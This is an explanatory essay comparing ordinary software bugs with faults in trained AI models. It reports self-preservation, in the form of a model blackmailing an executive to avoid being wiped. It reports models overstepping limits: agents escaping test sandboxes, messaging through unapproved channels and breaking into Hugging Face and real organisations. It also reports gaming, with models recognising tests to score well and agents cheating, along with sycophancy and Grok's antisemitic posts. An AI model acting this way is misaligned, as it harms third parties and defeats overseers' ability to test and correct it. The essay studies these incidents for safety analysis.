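*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a comparable fault, blackmail, in the Claude 4 models. In one test, the model handles email for a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

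### Reproducing the fault

The programmer types "O'Brien" and the program crashes. She types "Smith" and it doesn't. She could repeat this all day with the same results.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option an average of 22% of the time across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). It could behave well in one run and badly in the next. The rate also depended on details that shouldn't matter. For example, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Kane points out that even an added question mark can change a model's answer, and that most companies deliberately add some randomness.

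Many programmers would reply that their own systems do this too. Suppose two customers try to buy the last concert ticket. If the program checks availability for both customers before it records either sale, it sells the same ticket twice. This happens only when the two requests arrive within a few thousandths of a second of each other, so the program may run correctly for months and then fail on the busiest night of the year. Kane concedes that the list doesn't hold for distributed systems (programs spread over many computers), for code that does several things at once, or where software and human procedures interact. That's a big concession, because a bank's payment system has all three features, and veteran engineers spend much of their time on such systems.

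Still, an engineer who understands the ticket bug can describe the conditions that cause it and recreate them. A developer can replay one blackmail run exactly by saving the input and the random numbers, but that reproduces the fault for only one wording of one story.

### Finding the cause

The hotel's program keeps a log, which points to this line:

```
"INSERT INTO guests VALUES ('" + name + "')"
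```

The database uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. When the name is O'Brien, the database treats the O as the end of the text, can't interpret "Brien" and stops. This explains the crash for every name with an apostrophe, including names nobody has tried.

A model has no such line, and its training data are too large to search by eye. Kane calculates that reading one popular dataset, of 11.25 trillion words, would take a person more than 85,000 years. So Anthropic's researchers worked more like doctors, forming hypotheses and trying treatments. They had three:

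- Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Blackmail was a side effect of other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities.
- The safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, the first stage, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

They settled on the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations, whereas the tests required the model to act by itself using tools. If later training had caused the blackmail, more of it should have made the problem worse, but the model's behaviour improved. The team also trained a model on made-up stories about AIs behaving well, and it misbehaved less in the tests even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The researchers think the original model had treated the test as the opening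 of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

This is good detective work, and better than Kane's essay would lead one to expect. But the researchers say only that the gap was "largely responsible", and it doesn't explain why the model blackmailed Kyle in one run but not in another. Similarly, if the hotel's programmer learned that the crashes were largely due to too little testing with Irish names, she would know what to work on but not which line to change.

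Researchers occasionally come closer to finding the equivalent of a faulty line of code. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, put 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The researchers traced much of the effect to a single internal feature (a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept) connected with refusing requests, which kept the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning that feature down brought accuracy back up to 93%. The team asked readers to treat this as an early result, and had chosen the question format for its simplicity. Still, it shows that some faults in a trained model have causes small enough to find.

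### Changing the cause

The programmer replaces her faulty line:

```
db.execute("INSERT INTO guests VALUES (?)", [name])
```

The database now receives the name separately from the command and treats the apostrophe as an ordinary character. She can search the rest of the program for anything that depends on this line.

Nobody knew which weights to change to stop the blackmail, so Anthropic's researchers trained the model further on new examples. The table gives the average rate of bad behaviour in the three tests after several kinds of training. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word.

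| Extra training | Amount | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first attempt was the obvious patch, roughly 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in very similar situations, and it barely changed the rate. Showing the model good reasons did work, even in conversations where the advice was for a human facing the dilemma. To write this advice, the researchers had Claude draft each answer and then rewrite it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When they skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the fix depended on how well the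 answers were written, which is rarely true of a software patch.

The same patch can also affect different models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described part of this problem when machine-learning systems were far simpler. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the future work that today's shortcuts create. The engineers warned that systems that learn from data have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus extra ones that are hard to see because they don't appear in the code. Their best-known principle was "Changing Anything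 Changes Everything". A learned system mixes its inputs together, so nobody can adjust one in isolation.

Imagine a spam filter that gives each word points and marks a message as spam if the total is above 3. It learns the points for all the words together, unlike Paul Graham's filter, which calculated each word's number separately. In the training mail, "free" and "offer" almost always appear together, and the filter learns to give them 2 points each. Then job offers start going to junk, so an engineer removes "offer" from the words the filter can use and trains it again. To make up for the missing word, training raises "free" to about 4 points. A friend's message asking "Are you free on Friday?" now goes to junk, although nobody meant to change how the filter treats "free".

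Sculley and colleagues also warned against correcting one model's mistakes by training a second model on top of it. If someone later improves the first model, the second may keep correcting mistakes that no longer occur, and the whole system can get worse.

These authors based their warning on their experience maintaining large systems for a living. Someone who has maintained both programs and models may be more doubtful about patching models than a researcher who has only trained them. The paper is about maintenance costs, though, and doesn't predict that a model will pursue aims of its own.

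### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues first reported experiments in which one change to a model affected its behaviour across tasks. According to Nature's press release about the work, *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 artificial coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time, as intended.

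The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model a set of questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice in response to other questions. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including one from Alibaba.

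*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect did not appear in two control conditions, one where the training examples contained secure code and one where they contained insecure code for an educational purpose. These controls show that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the problem, even when the code is flawed, and that the apparent reason for writing the flawed code matters.

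*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that fits these results. It proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this theory, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so training on such examples makes the model more like a malicious character in general. The educational examples don't have this effect, because a teacher who writes flawed code for a class isn't malicious.

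Another explanation, suggested by the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. That could be part of it, but the controls count against any simple version, because harmless fine-tuning should cause wear too. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that later researchers found general bad behaviour easier to learn than the narrow kind. A model that became malicious in every situation fitted the training examples better than one that wrote bad code and was otherwise decent. The same article describes a survey, held before the experiments, in which AI safety experts, the people who worry most about such models, also failed to predict the result.

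The result means that a developer who changes one of a model's habits can't assume the others will stay the same. It doesn't mean that ordinary models are secretly hostile, because the experimenters deliberately used bad examples. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that good behaviour taught through narrow training may spread in the same way. Anthropic's success with ethical advice looks like an example.

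### Testing that it stays fixed

The hotel's programmer adds a test that enters "O'Brien" and checks that the booking goes through. The test runs every time anyone changes the program, so if a colleague brings the bug back next year, somebody will know within minutes.

Programmers disagree about whether software gets more reliable as people fix it. In the Hacker News discussion, an engineer who works on factory machines said that when a 30-year-old machine stops, the cause is a worn switch or a crushed cable, because decades of use have already exposed the faults in the code. Another commenter had seen plenty of people make code buggier while trying to fix it. Others suspected that old programs seem reliable because people threw the bad ones away. People keep fixed bugs from coming back mostly by continuing to test for them.

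Testing a model takes much more work. A model that resorts to blackmail in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without doing so. A developer needs about 300 runs without blackmail to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and that result applies only to the situations tested. At a 1% rate, an agent that met such situations a million times would resort to blackmail about 10,000 times.

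A lazy programmer could pass the O'Brien test by adding a special rule for guests called O'Brien, and the program would still crash for O'Neill. Anyone reading the code would spot the trick. Anthropic seems to have accidentally done something similar when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate fell to almost zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

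In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it had realised when it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences, and used it to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An ordinary program can also behave differently under test, but usually somebody has to write the code for that.

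Tests also miss faults that nobody thinks to look for. Evans told Qureshi that his team asked a Claude model how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. The model gave lower figures if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A user who asked only once could not notice the difference.

### How far repair has come

By mid-2026, Anthropic was using AI to speed up the repairs. Its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, published in August, describes how Claude looked for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The researchers measured the share of the "safety gap" that each method closed. If training raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 94 out of 100, it has gained 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85% of the gap.

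Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap for deception, and between 26% and 96% across the ten problems. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen during the search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It used just over 2,000 examples to close 65% of the gap, almost as much as the 72% that Anthropic's normal training had closed.

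This is real progress, and it is evidence against the view that models can't be repaired at all. But a programmer would hesitate to call a bug fixed if it still occurred 15% as often as before. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it measured side effects on only a limited set of abilities. Its monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the AI researchers at work.

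Kutasov and colleagues had more evidence that their own repairs lasted. The improvements from training on the constitution survived later reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests. In December, though, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentioned models that had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

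The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best on tests they had chosen, and warned that those tests couldn't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere. They also noticed that the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, a gap that persisted in Opus 4.5. Lindsey was writing seven months later, about more capable models doing a wider range of work. Repairs can generalise, but developers can't yet rely on them to do so.

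### Can anyone read the neurons?

Most of these difficulties would shrink if people could read a model as they read code. For years researchers thought a model's neurons, the small units that each produce one number, were a bad place to start because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so many teams built separate tools to untangle the concepts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems.

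In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the neurons had been mostly readable all along. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% of its neurons had one main function and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of another Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. One neuron is mostly about Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.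 That test is fairly easy, since random text rarely touches on a given neuron's topic. In a harder test, they silenced a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring the company or partnering with it. But researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about neurons, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* by comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning, including in models with emergent misalignment. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This fits the theory that bad training brings out a character the model had already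 learned.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at "unlearning", the closest equivalent to deleting a dangerous piece of code. Developers train a model to forget, say, how to carry out a cyberattack, and it then fails questions on the subject. With most of the methods they tested, the knowledge appeared to be hidden but still there. Testing the model's answers would have missed this flaw in the patches, but inspecting its neurons revealed it.

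Knowing what each neuron does is far from enough to predict what the model will do. Faults often come from how the parts interact, as Oxide's engineers found. The most optimistic version of Cammarata's argument is that neurons could be most of what the field needs, which Africa calls highly speculative. The models' reasoning is also getting harder to follow from their output. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

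### Which parts of the repair intuition survive?

Some ordinary repairs work as well on AI products as on other software, because they don't require anyone to understand the weights. A company can restore last week's version of a model exactly, since the weights are stored in a file. If an agent deletes customer records, a programmer can take away its permission to delete anything. Engineers who build control systems assume that any part may fail, so they add backups and independent checks, and they can do the same with a model. These safeguards are weaker if several copies of a model share the same fault, because the copies can fail in the same situations.

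The programmer's habit of learning from small failures also still works with trained models. Anthropic found the blackmail in a test set in a fictional company, before any real person was harmed, then worked out a probable cause and greatly reduced the problem. Saying "you can't patch an AI" overstates the case about as much as saying you can patch it like any other program.

Developers can't be confident that a repair to a trained model is local and permanent. A programmer who has fixed the apostrophe bug can explain why it won't come back, but a developer who has trained a model not to blackmail people can only report how often it still does so in a set of tests, and has to measure that again after every round of training. This is more like testing a drug than correcting a line of code. It can be good enough for a product whose failures are small and frequent, but it is much less reassuring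 when a failure would be rare and enormous, because nobody could run that test 300 times in the real world.

The repair argument also assumes that the fault doesn't interfere with the repair. A model that recognises tests can make a failed repair look successful, which the apostrophe bug can't do. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May that models weren't yet capable enough for faults like blackmail to be catastrophic. So far, developers have been able to try again when a repair fails.

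## When an AI system misbehaves, is that a bug?

A bug is a defect that makes a program behave differently from how its makers intended. By that definition, every incident in the table below was a bug, since no company intended its chatbot to post antisemitic abuse. But calling an incident a bug doesn't show whether the problem can come back. That depends on where the cause was, because a company can delete a faulty line of code but not a habit that a model has learned.

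| Incident | What went wrong | Where the cause lay | Fix | Did the fix remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI experiment, 2019 | A model learned to write the worst text it could | Written code | Correct the code and train again | Yes |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Answers got worse | Written code | Correct or undo three faults | Yes |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model flattered users | Learned behaviour | Restore the previous version | Only in part |
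| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Mixed | Delete old code and instructions | It removed the trigger |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Agents left a test and broke into other companies' systems | Mixed, and in dispute | Stronger isolation, monitoring, more training | Not yet known |
| Anthropic agents, 2026 | Agents broke into real systems during tests | Mixed, and in dispute | Much the same | Not yet known |

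### A reversed sign

In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training a language model to continue passages from books in ways that people liked. Paid workers compared possible continuations, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. Training then pushed the first model towards text with a high score:

score = rating − β × distance

The distance measures how far the model's writing has drifted from the original model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model produced cheerful gibberish such as "easily easily easily".

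While reorganising the code, somebody accidentally reversed the sign of the score. That alone would have rewarded gibberish. But the same mistake also reversed the penalty, and for that part of the formula the two reversals cancelled out. Here is the effect on three continuations, with invented numbers and β = 1:

| Continuation | Rating | Distance | Intended score | Score with one reversal | Score with both |
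|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and fluent | 4 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Obscene and fluent | −4 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gibberish | −4 | 10 | −14 | 14 | −6 |

The workers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished. They suggested copying the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

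This was plainly a programming error, but it doesn't fit the idea that bugs make a system weak. The model was fluent and good at its task, but that task was the opposite of the one its makers wanted. Correcting the sign doesn't change a model that has already finished training, because its weights still contain what it learned, so somebody has to train it again.

### Claude gets worse for a month

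The faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 were more ordinary. Users had been complaining since August that Claude's answers were getting worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests had gone to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected poor responses. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and ordinary code then picks from the likeliest. At least part of the trouble arose because a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, had translated some of that code wrongly.

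The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's statement that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". Engineers undid the faulty changes and corrected the routing, and none of the fixes that FAUN.dev lists involved retraining Claude. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, marked the incident resolved on 17 September, but FAUN.dev dates the last part of the routing fix, on Amazon's cloud service, to the following day.

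The trained model did make these bugs harder to notice. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bad answers looked at first like normal variation. If a calculator gives a wrong answer, somebody will report it the same day, but Claude answers somewhat differently every time, so a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model or a server is responsible.

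### Flattery without a faulty line

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

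OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, and it reported no coding mistake. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins 0.82 to 0.66. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.70, though the program can be working correctly in both cases.

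OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, since people generally like flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Two days after finishing the release, it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

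Removing the update didn't change users' liking for agreement or OpenAI's reasons to learn from their feedback. The company had been discussing flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the earlier version had some of the same problem. Willison (2025) called the incident "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's report to a good post-mortem of an outage. The report includes the timeline and missed warnings that an engineer would want, but it lists probable causes where a post-mortem would normally give a definite one.

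### Old instructions in Grok

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that the change had accidentally brought back old instructions. For 16 hours, these instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it published antisemitic replies. xAI deleted the old code and reorganised the system.

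Most programmers have seen an update reactivate something that should have been disabled, but here the old instructions were in English. One of them, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, began "You tell it like it is". The phrase doesn't mention Jews or Hitler, and its effect on a model depends on what the model has learned. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also points to an instruction xAI had added over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed too.

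About a week later, xAI explained more trouble, this time with Grok 4, in an account quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked for the model's surname, it searched the internet, found a popular joke and called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up what Elon Musk had said. xAI changed the instructions again. Deleting the old code had removed one trigger, but Grok apparently still tended to repeat whatever it found online.

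### Agents outside their tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several models could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in an environment that should have been closed off from the internet. The agents found ways out, exchanged messages through unapproved channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

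METR investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The known damage was limited, and Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal data but that it had found no changes to its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

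Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

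### The case for a badly run test

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks "rogue" is the wrong word for the OpenAI agents. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argues that the company built systems that could hack, gave them an impossible task and tools for attacking, put them in an insecure environment and didn't watch them. In her view, the agents did what their training had prepared them to do. She finds even their cooperation unsurprising, since companies train agents to work together. The language of their messages reminded her of hackers' forums from the early 2000s, which may well have been in the training data.

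Khlaaf has audited nuclear power plants, and she points out that a reactor can run out of control without being intelligent. People caused Chernobyl through negligence. She thinks that describing AI systems as agents with intentions benefits OpenAI, because it makes the products seem powerful and the company seem less responsible.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Many agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they kept hacking because they had read online that the scoring also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check the method, so days of break-ins gained them nothing.

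Better precautions would also have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Monitoring that the company already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in July didn't understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several missed warnings.

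Anthropic's first account of its own incidents fits this reading even better, because its models had no barrier to break through. They had false information about where they were, and their task was to attack whatever they found. The company called this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. It thought clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents.

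### The case for a task pursued past its limits

A weak barrier explains how an agent got out, but not why it then attacked another company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that breaking into another firm was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the test. He says OpenAI asked for a solution to a test and got something it clearly hadn't intended, but he doesn't claim that the model had malicious goals.

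Some agents noted the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but continued when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part and called what they saw unethical. The environment was equally insecure for all of them, so poor security can't explain why some refused and others didn't.

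OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. The company says this may have made the model more likely to use similar tactics in the test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

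Anthropic moved in the same direction. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September Anthropic went further and admitted that it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The July diagnosis had relied on the models' written reasoning, while the later one also used repeated runs and measurements of the models' internal activity.

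In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 said its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but never stopped for that reason, while a newer research model did stop.

A separate test at the UK AI Security Institute is even harder to blame on a poorly contained test environment, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that one of these was social engineering, or manipulating people. It places the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk.

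Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot. PBS quoted her as saying that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Khlaaf objected that the investigators had seen the agents' messages and reasoning but not the system logs, and had speculated. The messages and the break-ins happened whatever the logs contain, but she has a point about the missing logs, and nobody can measure "halfway".

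### The gate and the dog

Jerry Kaplan, who thinks fears of extinction are nonsense, told Lehmann that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but can't bite, and that agents are different. If a dog gets out through a gate somebody left open and bites a neighbour, the owner should have shut the gate, but has also learned that the dog will bite. Similarly, an agent's misbehaviour can reveal both a fault in its safeguards and something about the agent itself.

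The evidence suggests that both the setup and the model affect whether an AI system misbehaves. When OpenAI kept the test the same and added ordinary safeguards, the bad behaviour became much rarer. When Anthropic gave different models the same false information, they behaved differently. Anthropic admits that this comparison is weak, because the models were doing different exercises and there were only three incidents. It has better evidence from an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. That model then attacked simulated outside companies, and none of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree.

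None of this was a full loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that in both companies' incidents the models seemed to stay focused on their assigned tests rather than goals of their own. People also stopped the models. OpenAI ended the runs and locked the main model away, though its security alert came nine days after the agents obtained their first Hugging Face credentials. The incidents show that an agent can take serious unauthorised actions while pursuing only the goal it was given.

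The companies have done what they can to fix both the test environments and the models. They have strengthened the isolation of their tests and added monitors that can alert staff or end a run. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false. OpenAI is training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. Engineers can check the isolation in the usual way, by attacking it. It is harder to establish whether the training worked, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine that. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks.

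Some of the learned behaviour may come from ordinary bugs. Anthropic found that faulty training tasks, especially ones a model can complete only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and misconfigurations. A model can learn a habit from a mistake in code, as happened with the reversed sign in 2019, and correcting the mistake after training doesn't remove the habit. Engineers who find such mistakes before training starts are therefore doing alignment work.

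Regulators may not need to choose between the two readings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission is studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its questions. It could open formal investigations in December, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

### Bugs in everyone else's software

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The agents found more unknown flaws at Hugging Face. Programmers have said for decades that nearly all software is full of such flaws. If they are right, that includes the software people use to contain AI and the software that runs the banks, hospitals and websites an agent might reach once it gets out.

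Agents can sometimes break into systems without exploiting unknown flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude got into the three organisations' systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that the two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

The same ability can help defenders. OpenAI says its models found further flaws in the product they had escaped through, and that it reported these to the maker. Programmers can fix such flaws as usual, but everyone who runs the software still has to install the fix, and an attacker with a capable model can target those who haven't. A more capable AI system is therefore more dangerous in a world of buggy software, even if the system itself has no bugs.

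## What does working life in each profession teach about failure?

Programmers and machine-learning researchers who read about the same escaped AI agents will compare them with failures they already know. Programmers mostly know systems that did less than promised. Since 2012, machine-learning researchers have also seen several systems do more than their makers expected.

### Outages and intruders

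Programmers who look after a live system take turns being on call. When something breaks at three in the morning and customers can't pay, whoever is on call looks for what changed. Often the cause is that afternoon's update, and restoring the previous version brings the service back. After fifty such nights, a programmer can reasonably believe that failures are common, quickly noticed and nearly always reversible, although this experience comes only from companies that survived their outages.

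Security work, by contrast, teaches engineers to take little comfort from a fault being "very unlikely", because an opponent is looking for it. Suppose one request in a billion gives access that should be denied, and customers send a million requests a day. Ordinary use will trigger the flaw about once every three years, but an attacker who reads the code may send that request on the first afternoon. Security engineers are used to intelligent opponents, though until recently those opponents were always people.

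### Six overdoses

Many computing students learn about the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that it gave massive overdoses to six known patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and that some of them died.

The machine had two modes, which Feitelson describes in lecture slides on the case. For electron treatment, magnets spread out a weak beam that went straight to the patient. For X-ray treatment, a far stronger beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, so the patient's safety depended on the turntable's position matching the beam's strength.

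Suppose an operator typed X for X-ray out of habit, then went back and changed it to E for electrons. The computer had already started setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. If she finished the correction within that time, one part of the program turned the turntable to the electron position while another part kept the X-ray strength. The screen showed the correct prescription, but the patient got the strong beam with no target in the way. This is a race condition, the same kind of fault that can sell one concert ticket twice.

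According to SmartBear's *The Worst Computer Bugs in History*, a hospital physicist eventually reproduced the Therac-25's fault by typing extremely fast, and measured a radiation dose more than 100 times what the patient should have received. Slow beginners would never have triggered the fault. The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same fault in its software, but its hardware safety controls stopped it from hurting anyone, so its good record was evidence about its hardware. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains that the Therac-25 relied on the computer alone.

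People were also slow to notice malfunctions. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. Three months later, a woman treated there developed reddened skin in parallel stripes. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until they had understood later accidents.

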